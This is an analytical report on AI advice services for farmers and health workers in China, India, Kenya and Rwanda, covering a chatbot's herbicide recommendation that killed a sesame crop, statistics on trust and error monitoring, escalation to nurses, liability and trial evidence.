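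Wu's request may have had no good answer. *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议* (刘, 赵 and colleagues, 2024), a survey of weed control in Chinese sesame, found broadleaf weeds hard to control everywhere, partly because of a serious shortage of usable herbicides. *芝麻田苗后阔叶杂草除草剂筛选及安全性评价* (苏, 牛 and colleagues) reports pot experiments in Henan province that tested 17 herbicides against broadleaf weeds and found only two that were highly safe for sesame. An agronomist would probably have told Wu that no single spray would do what he wanted. The app instead gave him a complete plan that looked as competent as its earlier answers about fertiliser.

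The herbicide may also harm the next crop. Official guidance from the northern province of Heilongjiang, 黑龙江省农业农村厅's *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, advises farmers not to sow maize, rice, rapeseed, potatoes or vegetables for a year after a high dose of fomesafen. The risk in Chuzhou is uncertain because Litchi News does not report the dose and Heilongjiang is much colder than Anhui. But if Wu asked the same app what to sow in the dead field and followed its answer, he could lose a second crop.

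### How thin the sourcing is

Much of the coverage seems to go back to one interview. The Guangzhou newspaper 新快报 published *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) on 1 August, and the portal's version appeared two days later in nearly the same words. The reporter saw Wu's conversation with the app, so Wu probably remembered its recommendation correctly. But the article does not give his exact question or mention any laboratory test of the plants.

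The evidence that fomesafen was the cause is indirect. The app named it when Wu asked what had gone wrong, but the same app had recommended it. The shop and the technician described what the chemical generally does. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026), citing the Malaysian newspaper China Press, says that technicians inspected the fields. It also gives an estimated loss of 150,000 yuan, a little over 20,000 US dollars, but doesn't explain how the estimate was calculated.

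百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), a post from a television channel in Guizhou province, identifies the app as Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. Litchi News does not name the app.

*AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, makes the field about six times too large. The Chinese reports give its area as 150 mu, which is about 25 acres. Researchers who count or add up such entries would repeat the error.

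The account is still plausible, because fomesafen would be expected to kill sesame and the reporter saw the recommendation. But it is only one case, and Doubao has so many users that even a very rare failure will happen to someone. It had 382 million monthly users in June 2026, according to *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026), an article about lawsuits over Doubao's answers from the Chinese business outlet 财通社.

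### A farmer who could have checked

Wu had more help within reach than many farmers in Africa or India. Staff at the nearby shop knew that fomesafen would kill sesame. Technicians answer pesticide questions on Anhui's public phone line, 12316, and township agricultural staff can visit fields. A pesticide's label also lists the crops it is registered for. Wu could have used any of these before spraying, but after a year of good advice he no longer saw a reason to.

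He could also have tested the mixture on one mu first, which would have put about 1,000 yuan of sesame at risk instead of 150,000. This would have worked because the damage appeared within a day. A small trial would be less useful for a fertiliser dose whose effect appears only at harvest.

A line in small print at the top of the conversation warned that AI-generated content may be wrong and that users should verify it. Wu said he had never noticed it, and that a single sentence of caution in the plan itself would have saved his crop. He may be right, but another case suggests that warnings do not always work. In June 2026 a user reportedly fell ill after Doubao identified a mushroom from a housing estate as an edible species. A vice-president of Douyin Group, quoted in 潇湘晨报's *抖音副总裁回应“豆包误判蘑菇致用户中毒”* (2026), said that the same reply had named a poisonous lookalike and strongly advised against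 eating the mushrooms if they were wild. This is the company's account, and the user may remember the exchange differently. If it is accurate, the user acted on the identification despite reading a specific warning in the same reply.

### What a hundred good answers prove

Wu's growing trust seems reasonable, since people judge human advisers by the same kind of record. A simple calculation shows how much one can conclude from such a record.

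Suppose that an app gives a wrong answer with probability p, independently each time. The chance of n sound answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which a run that good would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The exact formula gives these bounds:

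| Sound answers in a row | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

After 100 correct answers in a row, a farmer can be fairly sure that the error rate is no higher than about 3%. If the rate is really 1%, the chance of at least one wrong answer in the next 100 is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Out of 1,000 farmers who use such an app, about 366 will get no wrong answers in their first 100. These farmers have the best reason to stop checking, but about 232 of them will get at least one wrong answer in their next 100.

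The calculation also assumes that the farmer recognises every mistake, which is rarely true. When users notice only a share d of the mistakes, the bound rises to about 3/(n × d). A farmer who would notice one mistake in five and has received 100 apparently good answers can conclude only that the error rate is below about 15%. Users who cannot check the advice learn the least from their record of past answers, even if that record looks perfect.

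### Why easy questions say little about dangerous ones

The 3/n rule treats all questions as equally difficult. In practice, most of a farmer's questions are probably routine, and a model can learn from plenty of sound advice about them. A question about herbicides for a minor crop is much rarer, and the model's training texts may deal mainly with other crops.

An app that was always right about routine matters but wrong about half of the dangerous ones, which make up one question in a hundred, would have an overall error rate of 0.5%. A user would have a 61% chance of seeing no mistake in 100 questions. If two of those questions were dangerous, only those two would be evidence of the app's error rate on dangerous questions. If the app answered both correctly, the 95% upper bound on that rate would still be 78%.

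People seem to carry their trust in an AI from one kind of question to another, even when skill at one is no evidence of skill at the other. 财通社 describes a man in Zhejiang province who used Doubao almost daily to organise contracts and documents, and who therefore trusted it to choose an auspicious date for his mother's burial. When he asked again, the answer was that the date was unlucky, but the family had already invited the relatives.

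These are anecdotes, and the experiments cannot confirm them. The Pakistani physicians worked for 75 minutes and the British participants completed at most two scenarios, so neither study could show trust growing over a year. Testing this would require following the same users for months and recording when they stop checking the advice.

If trust does grow this way, a more accurate app can cause more harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that an app's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, and users, who now see fewer mistakes, follow 90% of the wrong answers instead of 30%. Users would then act on 1.8 wrong answers per 100 answers given, up from 1.5. They would also gain from following more of the good advice, so the better app could still be worth having, but its operator cannot assume that harm falls with the error rate.

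The cost of a mistake is a better guide to when to check the app's advice than the app's record. A call to the hotline might have cost Wu 20 yuan of his time, and his crop was worth 150,000 yuan. If the call would have exposed the mistake, it was worth making whenever the chance of losing the crop was above 1 in 7,500. By the 3/n rule, he would have needed 22,500 sound answers to equally dangerous questions before he could be confident that the risk was below that level. A mistake about when to water costs a few yuan, so that question doesn't justify a call even if the app is often wrong.

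## Finding errors after launch, and who must act on them

Wu's sesame was dying a day after he sprayed it, and he still had his conversation with the AI to show a reporter. Most errors are harder to trace. Patients change clinics, harvests come months later and also depend on the rain, and users who don't recognise bad advice don't report it. The operator's logs record questions and answers but not what happened afterwards, so the operator can't tell from them whether a user left satisfied or gave up.

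### Ratings, reviews and follow-up calls

User ratings are the easiest check to run. ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in the Indian state of Rajasthan, attached a poll to a fifth of its answers. Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) report in *ASHABot* that 95.7% of poll responses rated the answer helpful. Like the 99.5% thumbs-up rate at Penda, this figure mostly measures whether users liked the answer. Users vote before they see how the advice turns out, and they include the people least able to spot a mistake.

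An expert who reads a sample of conversations can catch a banned pesticide or a tenfold dose. *Generative AI for Farming* (Loukides, 2024) reports that Digital Green's staff were reading 15% of Farmer.Chat's logs in 2024. But an agronomist who sees only the text cannot tell that the software misheard the question, or that the farmer had already fertilised the field. Experts also differ in how strict they are. Before ASHABot's launch, one doctor gave its answers an average accuracy score of 94% and another gave 85%.

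An LLM can grade every conversation cheaply, but its grades depend on which answers it uses for comparison. Ramjee and colleagues had an LLM compare ASHABot's answers to 50 questions with answers from three groups of health workers. The same chatbot answers scored 88% for accuracy against the doctors' answers and 96% against those of nurse-midwives, who had the least training.

*SIM-UT* (2026) describes a test in which software also plays the patient, such as a woman who writes short messages in a mix of Swahili and English. One of the grader's criteria for Kenya is whether a reply fits the user's condition, circumstances and stage of life. A reply could meet that criterion and still contain the wrong dose, so correctness needs a separate criterion. Simulated patients are also an uncertain guide to real ones, as the British experiment with ten medical scenarios showed.

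Digital Green also reruns a fixed set of questions with approved answers. This is a good way to catch damage from a software update, such as the shifts in tuberculosis scores, but it can't reveal errors on questions outside the set.

Of these methods, only follow-up calls are designed to measure outcomes. They work only if people answer. Most of Penda's patients did not, and they may have fared worse than those who did. But in a trial of PROMPTS, a text-message service for Kenyan mothers, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 92% of eligible women late in pregnancy and 90% after the birth, giving them phone credit worth just under a dollar for each survey (*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*). Even when people answer, callers can learn that a baby is ill but can seldom tell whether the advice was to blame without a case review or a comparison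 group.

Incident reports contain the most detail about what went wrong, but only if someone is willing to file one.

### How many answers to review

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful. An expert who reads 400 random answers, the sample size used in the quarterly eye-screening audit in Tamil Nadu, will find about four harmful ones. The chance of finding none is only 1.8% (0.99⁴⁰⁰), so the review is very likely to reveal the problem. But it gives only a rough estimate of how often harmful answers occur, because four in 400 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.3% and 2.5%.

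Detecting a change takes many more reviews. The formula used for the Kenyan trial gives the number needed in each of two periods for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%:

n = 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

| Rise in harmful answers | Reviews needed per period |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

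With 400 reviews per period, an operator would detect a doubling of the error rate from 1% to 2% only about one time in five. At five minutes per answer, an expert would need about 190 hours, or roughly five working weeks, to review 2,300 answers. The chance of detecting a change depends on the number of reviews, so a promise to read 15% of conversations means little without the total. That share is 150 answers a month for a service that gives 1,000, and 15,000 for one that gives 100,000.

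Operators can review fewer conversations by focusing on those where harm is likely. Suppose that questions about doses and danger signs make up 10% of conversations but account for 80% of the harmful answers. The harmful rate in those conversations is then 8%, and detecting a doubling takes only about 255 reviews per period. Operators still need to review a small random sample of the other 90%, because they may be wrong about where harmful answers occur.

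An automated grader can do some of the sorting. If a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, then out of 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, it flags 90 harmful and 495 sound. Experts would find the 90 harmful answers by reading those 585, but would have to read about 9,000 random answers to find as many. The grader may miss the other ten because it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot. Experts also have to read some of the answers it cleared to estimate how many harmful ones it missed, as the Chinese cytologists did with cleared slides.

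These figures assume that the experts are always right. If they wrongly flag 1% of sound answers, about half of the eight answers they flag in a sample of 400 will be sound. Having a second expert review each flagged answer would remove many of these false alarms but would not catch harmful answers that the first expert missed.

### When the chatbot asks a supervisor

Reviews find errors after the user has read the answer. Some services instead pass difficult questions to a person first, which is called escalation. Microsoft Research and Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit, ran the ASHABot chatbot for 107 days in 2024 with 20 accredited social health activists (ASHAs) and 15 nurse-midwives. The chatbot's users are ASHAs, village volunteers with three to four weeks of initial training. The nurse-midwives, who supervise them, have 18 months of training.

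The chatbot searches approved documents and uses GPT-4 to write an answer. If it finds nothing suitable, it replies "I don't know" and sends the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three of them agree, it combines their replies into an answer for the ASHA. Doctors must approve anything this process adds to the document library.

ASHABot could not answer 264 of 1,612 clinical questions, or 16.4%. It sent 6,915 requests for help with these questions to a group of 15 nurse-midwives, who accepted 1,491. That is about 26 requests per question, so it must have asked many of them more than once about the same question. The nurse-midwives reached agreement on 19 of the 264 questions. Reaching agreement took an average of 59 hours, and by then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere.

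The nurse-midwives had good reasons to ignore it. They received no pay for answering, and some found the questions too basic. Others could not tell what a question meant and had no way to ask through the system, for example when an ASHA asked about a dose without saying whether it was for the mother or the newborn. Most also preferred silence to looking ignorant. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one told the researchers. Requiring three answers makes a single supervisor's mistake less dangerous, but in this trial it mostly left questions unanswered.

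The errors in ordinary answers are harder to count. In a pilot, Khushi Baby's field workers asked 374 questions and judged 9 of the 299 answers they received (3%) to be inaccurate. Three of the nine came from discrepancies in government documents, such as conflicting doses. The team fixed these discrepancies before the launch, so the later error rate may have been lower. The chatbot itself answered roughly 1,350 clinical questions, so an error rate of 3% would mean about 40 inaccurate answers, and a rate of 1% would mean about 13.

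The ASHAs noticed none of the chatbot's errors. Of the 18 whom Ramjee and colleagues interviewed, only the most active user recalled any answers that conflicted with what she believed. She recalled two, and the chatbot was right both times. In one case it had recommended taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, while she thought they should be taken at night after food. She asked her nurse-midwife, who wrongly agreed with her. An operator that relied on user reports here would have missed every error and investigated two correct answers. The nurse-midwife's mistake also shows that checking with a person may not help if that person knows less than the chatbot.

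ASHAs checked the chatbot carefully at first by asking questions whose answers they knew. They checked less as it kept answering correctly, much as Wu did, although a field worker had warned them in training that it could be wrong.

Privacy made the chatbot useful but also kept some mistakes from supervisors. One ASHA mixed up the vaccines of two babies in a crowded session. She did not tell a nurse-midwife or doctor, because ASHAs had been scolded for not knowing things. She asked the chatbot instead, which told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month, and she stopped worrying. The project kept these conversations from supervisors, as it had promised. Without that promise she might not have asked anyone, but a vaccination error should reach a nurse who can check on the babies. An operator could keep ordinary questions private and tell users in advance that a nurse will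 follow up on any that suggest a patient is at risk.

ASHABot had one inexpensive feature that exposed errors. When it could not answer a spoken question, it displayed its transcript so the ASHA could correct it. Some ASHAs then trusted voice input less and stopped using it for critical questions, which was sensible given the error rates of speech recognition in Indian languages. Farm chatbots could likewise show a transcript of every spoken question.

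### A paid help desk for Kenyan mothers

PROMPTS, a service from the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, passes escalated questions to people whose job is to answer them. Women enrol free at public clinics, receive advice and appointment reminders by text message, and can send questions back. At first one agent answered up to 100 questions a day, according to a customer case study by AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business. The service now receives 10,000 to 12,000 a day.

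Vatsa and colleagues describe software that labels each message by subject and urgency, answers routine questions, and passes the rest to trained agents. These agents work around the clock and reply to high-priority cases within one minute. At the time of the trial, the software handled about 86% of cases. More recently, it answered about 70% and sent the rest to about a dozen nurses, according to Hamilton's article *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*. The Rockefeller Foundation, which published the article, funds some of this work.

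Thirty per cent of the daily questions is 3,000 to 3,600, so each of the 12 nurses would have 250 to 300 a day even if all of them worked every day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves less than two minutes per question, and some cases also need a phone call. PROMPTS can probably keep its one-minute promise only because the software puts urgent messages first.

Patients therefore depend on that sorting. Jacaranda's director of technology told Hamilton that the model classifies type and urgency with 90–93% accuracy, which means roughly 700 to 1,200 wrong labels a day. Many will be harmless, such as a question about diet filed under exercise. The dangerous errors are urgent messages labelled routine, and overall accuracy does not show how many there are. If 5% of messages were urgent, software that labelled every message routine would be 95% accurate and would miss every emergency. Jacaranda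 could estimate the number by having nurses read a random sample of the messages the software answered alone.

*Script Gap* (2025) tested how well LLMs sorted real messages to an Indian maternal-health service and found them less reliable when people wrote Indian languages in Latin letters. The models had instructions to label a message an emergency if it could plausibly describe one, even if it gave no details of severity. Like a low cut-off score for a chest X-ray, this rule trades more false alarms for fewer missed emergencies.

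PROMPTS also checks what happens after it gives advice. Hamilton describes two women, one with a severe headache, fever and bleeding, and one whose unborn baby had stopped moving. The service told both to go to hospital, and nurses later phoned to make sure they had received treatment. A funder naturally picks stories that ended well, but the calls would also reveal cases that ended badly. AI4D reports that 90% of high-risk cases reach hospital care. That figure presumably covers only cases that someone recognised as high-risk, so it would leave out urgent messages that got a routine reply.

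The trial by Vatsa and colleagues is better evidence of the service's overall effect. They randomly assigned 40 health facilities to offer PROMPTS or not and enrolled 6,139 women. Women at the PROMPTS facilities scored slightly higher on knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care and the content of their postnatal care. The differences were 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

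The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, the outcome a fast help desk should affect most. The confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.08 standard deviations, so a small benefit is possible. The trial relied on women's reports of their own behaviour and was too small to measure effects on health. It also tested the whole package rather than the help desk alone, so it can't show how often the help desk gave a wrong answer or missed an emergency.

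PROMPTS's one-minute replies apply only to urgent cases, and ASHABot's 59-hour replies needed three people to agree, so the two times are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the gap probably comes from staffing. Jacaranda employs nurses for this work and schedules them at night, while ASHABot relied on busy supervisors to do it alongside their other duties, and none of them replied after 5 p.m. An operator that promises human backup should publish how many questions people answer and how quickly.

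### Who has to correct a mistake

An operator that finds a harmful answer has to correct the software and warn the people who have already acted on the answer. This is easier with a chatbot than with printed leaflets, because the operator can check the logs to see who received the answer. If a farm service discovers that it has been recommending ten times the right dose of an insecticide, it can message every farmer who asked about that insecticide. Whether the law requires such a warning depends on the country and on how the company describes its chatbot.

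The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models divides responsibility among developers, the organisations that deploy the models, and governments. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models for use in health. It also calls for independent audits after release of models used on a large scale, with published results broken down by type of user. These audits would address the weakness of pre-launch tests, but WHO's guidance is not binding.

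National rules focus on the period before launch. Mirugwe argues that regulators around the world accept accuracy on test data as the main condition for approval, without requiring a trial among the people who will use the product. India's 2025 draft guidance places AI that reads medical images in Class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, and requires clinical validation. The guidance would apply to the eye and X-ray software in this field. The validation would help Indian clinics most if it used photographs from ordinary health centres.

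Experience in the United States suggests that many faults remain after approval. Mirugwe reports that of 950 AI-enabled devices the US regulator had authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled, mostly for diagnostic errors, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls depend on hospitals and manufacturers noticing and reporting faults, so a country with few recalls may have safer software, or it may have nobody checking for faults.

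Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if the decision significantly affects them. This right probably does not apply to AI Consult, because a clinical officer makes the decision. PROMPTS comes closer to what the law describes when it classifies a text message as routine and answers it without a nurse, although a court might not regard advice as a decision.

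General-purpose assistants often fall outside medical device law, which usually depends on what the manufacturer says the product is for. Since 2020, for example, India's definition of a medical device has included software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. A company that offers an assistant for any question can argue that it does not intend either use, even if many people ask about their symptoms. If a clinic network builds a diagnostic tool on the same model, the tool has a medical purpose and its operator is likely to need approval. The rules may therefore place the greatest burden on the organisations that test and supervise their products. Crop advice is not a medical purpose, so device law would not have covered Wu's herbicide question in any country.

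Companies also limit their liability by contract. In its consumer terms in early 2025, OpenAI told users to check answers before relying on them and capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid over the previous 12 months. For free users, the cap was $100. Wu used a different company's app, but a $100 cap would cover less than 0.5% of his estimated loss of more than $20,000. Consumer law can override these terms in some countries, but a smallholder would need a lawyer to find out whether it does.

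Telling users to check answers gives the work to the people least able to do it. The nurse-midwives in Rajasthan worried about being blamed for answers they gave in their spare time, and a clinical officer who follows a bad recommendation has still signed the prescription. A health ministry or donor that pays for a service has more bargaining power than its users. It can require the operator to name a person with authority to switch the software off, set a deadline for warning affected users, and report the results of regular reviews.

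### When the service itself closes

Even a service that gives good advice fails its users if it stops. Babyl, the Rwandan arm of the British company Babylon Health, let patients consult nurses and doctors by phone and used software to help sort them by symptoms. By August 2023 it had registered 2.4 million people and carried out more than 3.5 million consultations, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026) reports that it covered 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities under a ten-year agreement with the government.

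Babylon lost $221 million in 2022, and two of its US subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy. On 7 August 2023, Rwanda's health minister met the head of Babyl to draw up a contingency plan. Later that month, Babyl's managing director said services were continuing without interruption, while the ministry told people to seek treatment at their nearest health facility. Babyl had closed by the end of September.

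Accounts differ on why the service closed. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* describes a halt "for system redesign" and argues that dependence on donors and poor links with clinics contributed. Its interviews ended in January 2023, before the closure was announced, so they are good evidence of the service's weaknesses but cannot show why it closed. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* attributes the closure to the parent company's finances, which fits the timing better. Patients in Rwanda could not have foreseen financial trouble at the parent company from the quality of their consultations.

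The quality of Babyl's care seems to have been good. For *The Medium Matters* (2025), Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues sent actors with rehearsed symptoms to Rwandan clinics and had others phone for a consultation, 2,532 visits in all. Care by phone was better than care in person for respiratory infections and equally good for malaria. It was also faster and cheaper, and clinicians gave in to requests for unnecessary antibiotics in person but not over the phone. Babyl was the country's largest digital health provider, so these results are a reasonable guide to the care its patients lost.

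Rural users had also saved 2,000 to 3,000 Rwandan francs, about $2 to $3, each time they called instead of travelling. But many people had never been able to use the service. All the participants over 50 in *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* needed an agent's help, and 5 of the 12 health centres in the study had no agent. Younger and better-educated patients, who had been the most active users, therefore lost the most when the service closed.

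Clinic staff had never had access to Babyl's consultation records. When Babyl stopped, patients who returned to the clinics probably arrived without a history of the care they had received by phone.

Rwanda has since built some of what was missing. Its health ministry developed e-Ubuzima, a shared electronic records system that was active in 15 districts by April 2025 and let patients book appointments through an app, according to Daba Finance's *Rwanda Races to Fully Digitize Public Health System by End-2025* (2025). allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that records now link community health workers, health centres and hospitals, and that officials credit digital systems with part of a 30% fall in maternal deaths over two years. No comparison group supports that claim. Shared records fix the problem that Babyl's clinics complained about, but patients who book through the app still have to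 make the trip that a phone consultation would have spared them.

A government can prepare for a closure by requiring in the contract several months' notice, a copy of patients' records in a form that clinics can read, and money set aside to keep a phone line open during the handover. The choice of model also matters, because a service built on a model that only its developer hosts has to change when the developer withdraws it. PROMPTS uses Llama 3, whose weights Jacaranda can keep and run on another company's computers. Neither measure covers the wages of the help desk's nurses, who must be paid every month for as long as women send questions.

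## How far the evidence carries over to general-purpose assistants

The help desk for Kenyan mothers pays nurses to answer questions its software cannot. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Doubao usually have nobody to do this, but health workers and farmers already ask them for advice. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 36 doctors, nurses and community health extension workers in Lagos, Nigeria, in March 2024. Twenty-one had used ChatGPT, ten of them for medical purposes. Five of those ten were doctors, and only one was an extension worker, the group with the least training. Participants had responded to an open call, so these shares may not be typical, and use has probably grown since. Among farmers, Wu had relied on a general-purpose assistant for over a year before he lost his sesame, but one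 case doesn't show how common this is.

### The programmes behind wider use

Large donors now promote AI advice in clinics. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* announces a $50 million pilot with the Gates Foundation to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is $50,000 per clinic, part of it in technology and technical support. HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) names Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries. The planned uses are patient intake, triage, follow-up, referrals and medical information in local languages. GeekWire reports that the partners want to support health workers rather than replace them.

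In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). It also has a $200 million partnership with Anthropic (Rinaldi, 2026, *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA*). This funding comes as governments cut other aid. Horizon 1000 launched about a year after the United States shut down its aid agency, USAID (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. The cuts also affect safety, because advice to go to a clinic is useful only if the clinic still has staff and medicines.

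These programmes will probably produce tools that resemble AI Consult more than an open chat app. The tools may run on the same model as the app on a nurse's phone, but an operator can add local guidelines, connect them to patient records and check their answers. A nurse who opens ChatGPT herself gets none of this. Evidence from field deployments therefore applies more directly to the programmes than to the app.

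### The advice that people get now

Bill Gates argued in Rwanda in July 2026 that bringing AI to Africa only after richer countries had benefited would deepen health inequality (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026). The case for moving early is strong, because an assistant that makes many mistakes can still be the best adviser available. According to WHO, only about a quarter of patients in Africa get both the right diagnosis and the right treatment. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. More clinics would not have saved those people without better care.

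Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers have limited clinical training and follow a fixed decision tree. The tree may not cover unusual cases, according to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*. Rutunda and colleagues collected questions from 101 of these workers and had local doctors and nurses answer them as an advice line would, if one existed. Experts then scored a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including omissions and understanding of the local context.

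The two best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners on every criterion, by 0.83 points on average. The models' scores fell by only 0.15 points when the experts tested them in Kinyarwanda. An LLM's answer cost less than half a cent, compared with $3.80 for a nurse's and $5.43 for a doctor's. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, supports the same conclusion.

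The clinicians' answers were shorter, which lowered their scores for omissions (3.4 for doctors and 3.3 for nurses) but helped them avoid irrelevant content (4.0 for both). A health worker with a sick child in front of her may prefer a short answer. The questions were also better than those a general-purpose assistant would normally receive. In a day's training on how to describe a case, the health workers were told to record in a quiet place and give the patient's age and sex. Nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions, about one in five, for reasons such as inaudible recordings and missing facts, and linguists corrected the transcripts.

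In Lagos, Munnee and colleagues tested how health workers' answers change when they use an LLM themselves. The 36 participants each answered 15 questions that women had asked at a health outreach event, first with their usual resources and then with GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Four clinicians rated the 1,080 answers without knowing which ones ChatGPT had helped to write. On a five-point scale, the median ratings for completeness, empathy and overall preference rose from 3 to 4. The medians for accuracy and safety stayed at 4, although those ratings also shifted upwards. With ChatGPT, the extension workers' median ratings matched those of the unaided doctors on all six criteria.

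Part of the gain may come from practice, because everyone answered the questions unaided first and then again with ChatGPT. The answers with ChatGPT were also 60% longer, and the raters may have rewarded length, as raters in Rwanda seem to have done. Even so, the gain supports the case for deployment, because the participants were using GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's.

In the same study, extension workers gained the most from ChatGPT and disagreed with it the least. Asked whether they sometimes disagreed with its responses, extension workers gave a median score of 1 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for both doctors and nurses. Eight women without medical training compared answers, and in 70% of comparisons they trusted the extension workers' ChatGPT-assisted version more. If a worker had missed a mistake, the patient would probably have believed it too.

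### Two trials with Chinese patients

Two randomised trials in China gave chatbots to patients. The first, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), studied 2,069 patients at two teaching hospitals in western China. Many patients there see a specialist without first seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist starts with no information. Two-thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes answering a chatbot's questions about their symptoms and history, and the chatbot then wrote a report for the specialist.

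Consultations took 3.1 minutes with the chatbot and 4.4 without it. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading before each visit, so the net saving was a little over a minute. Patients found it easier to communicate, and they did as well alone with the chatbot as with an assistant beside them. Specialists rated the reports 3.7 out of 5 for coordinating care, compared with 1.7 in the control group, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

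The researchers found no detectable difference between the groups in the specialists' notes. They take this as evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, which is reassuring, but the notes also show no sign of better decisions. Expert reviewers rated the chatbot's reports well above the specialists' notes, but the comparison favoured the chatbot because it left out the few cases in which the two disagreed and included those in which the specialist had written nothing.

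Tao and colleagues also trained the chatbot on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics. In simulated cases, its score for diagnosis fell from 4.7 to 2.5, and it failed to give a diagnosis 30% of the time, because it had learned the clinicians' omissions. Local data can therefore make a model worse where local care is poor, so a locally trained model may not be safer than a general one.

The second trial, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, is weaker evidence about chatbots than its size suggests. All 2,113 participants consulted the same chatbot, and only half first received short videos about how to use it, so the higher health awareness in that half is a result of the videos. The researchers could not include a group with ordinary care, partly because doctors were reluctant to let them record consultations. Instead, they compared the chatbot's conversations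 with 110 recordings from clinics and 110 consultations from a telemedicine site. Experts scored the chatbot 4.1 for diagnosis, the clinics 2.9 and the telemedicine doctors 2.3. However, the researchers did not randomly assign patients to these groups, and in 39% of the clinic recordings the clinician examined the patient, which no chatbot can do.

The researchers also report that all the chatbot's responses were safe and free of hallucinations. Penda's first internal review also found no unsafe replies, but outside doctors later found some. A perfect record over thousands of responses is more likely to come from lenient criteria than from a flawless model.

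In the trial, participants who had not received the videos rated their own understanding of their health needs at 3.7 out of 5, while evaluators who read their conversations rated it at 2.3. The videos narrowed this gap but did not close it. People who overestimate how well they have understood a conversation have little reason to seek a second opinion.

### Favourable sites and missing patients

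Most of this evidence is expert ratings, and the trial of AI Consult found better notes but no clear improvement in outcomes. In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned of "premature celebration" after two earlier studies of AI Consult gave different results.

The sites were also favourable. Penda is a private urban network that regularly audits its clinics, and the Chinese hospitals had specialists who would see every patient. Researchers seldom test an assistant where no doctor is nearby to rate or correct it, although the argument for deployment is strongest there.

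Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies of medical AI that had reached clinical use. Across all of them, the software was right 81.7% of the time and clinicians 77.8%. The advantage depended on who the patients were:

| Patients | AI accuracy | Clinician accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the country or city where developers built the model | 82.9% | 77.3% |
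| From another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| From lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Only about eight groups of patients came from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income ones, which is too few to tell equal performance from a real disadvantage. The review's search ended in January 2024, and most of the systems it covered read scans or other test results, so it is better evidence about software like the retinal classifiers than about LLMs. LLMs learn from a much wider range of material and did well in Rwanda, but they have a similar weakness. Suzman writes in the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026) that the data, infrastructure and markets behind AI are concentrated in a handful of wealthy countries.

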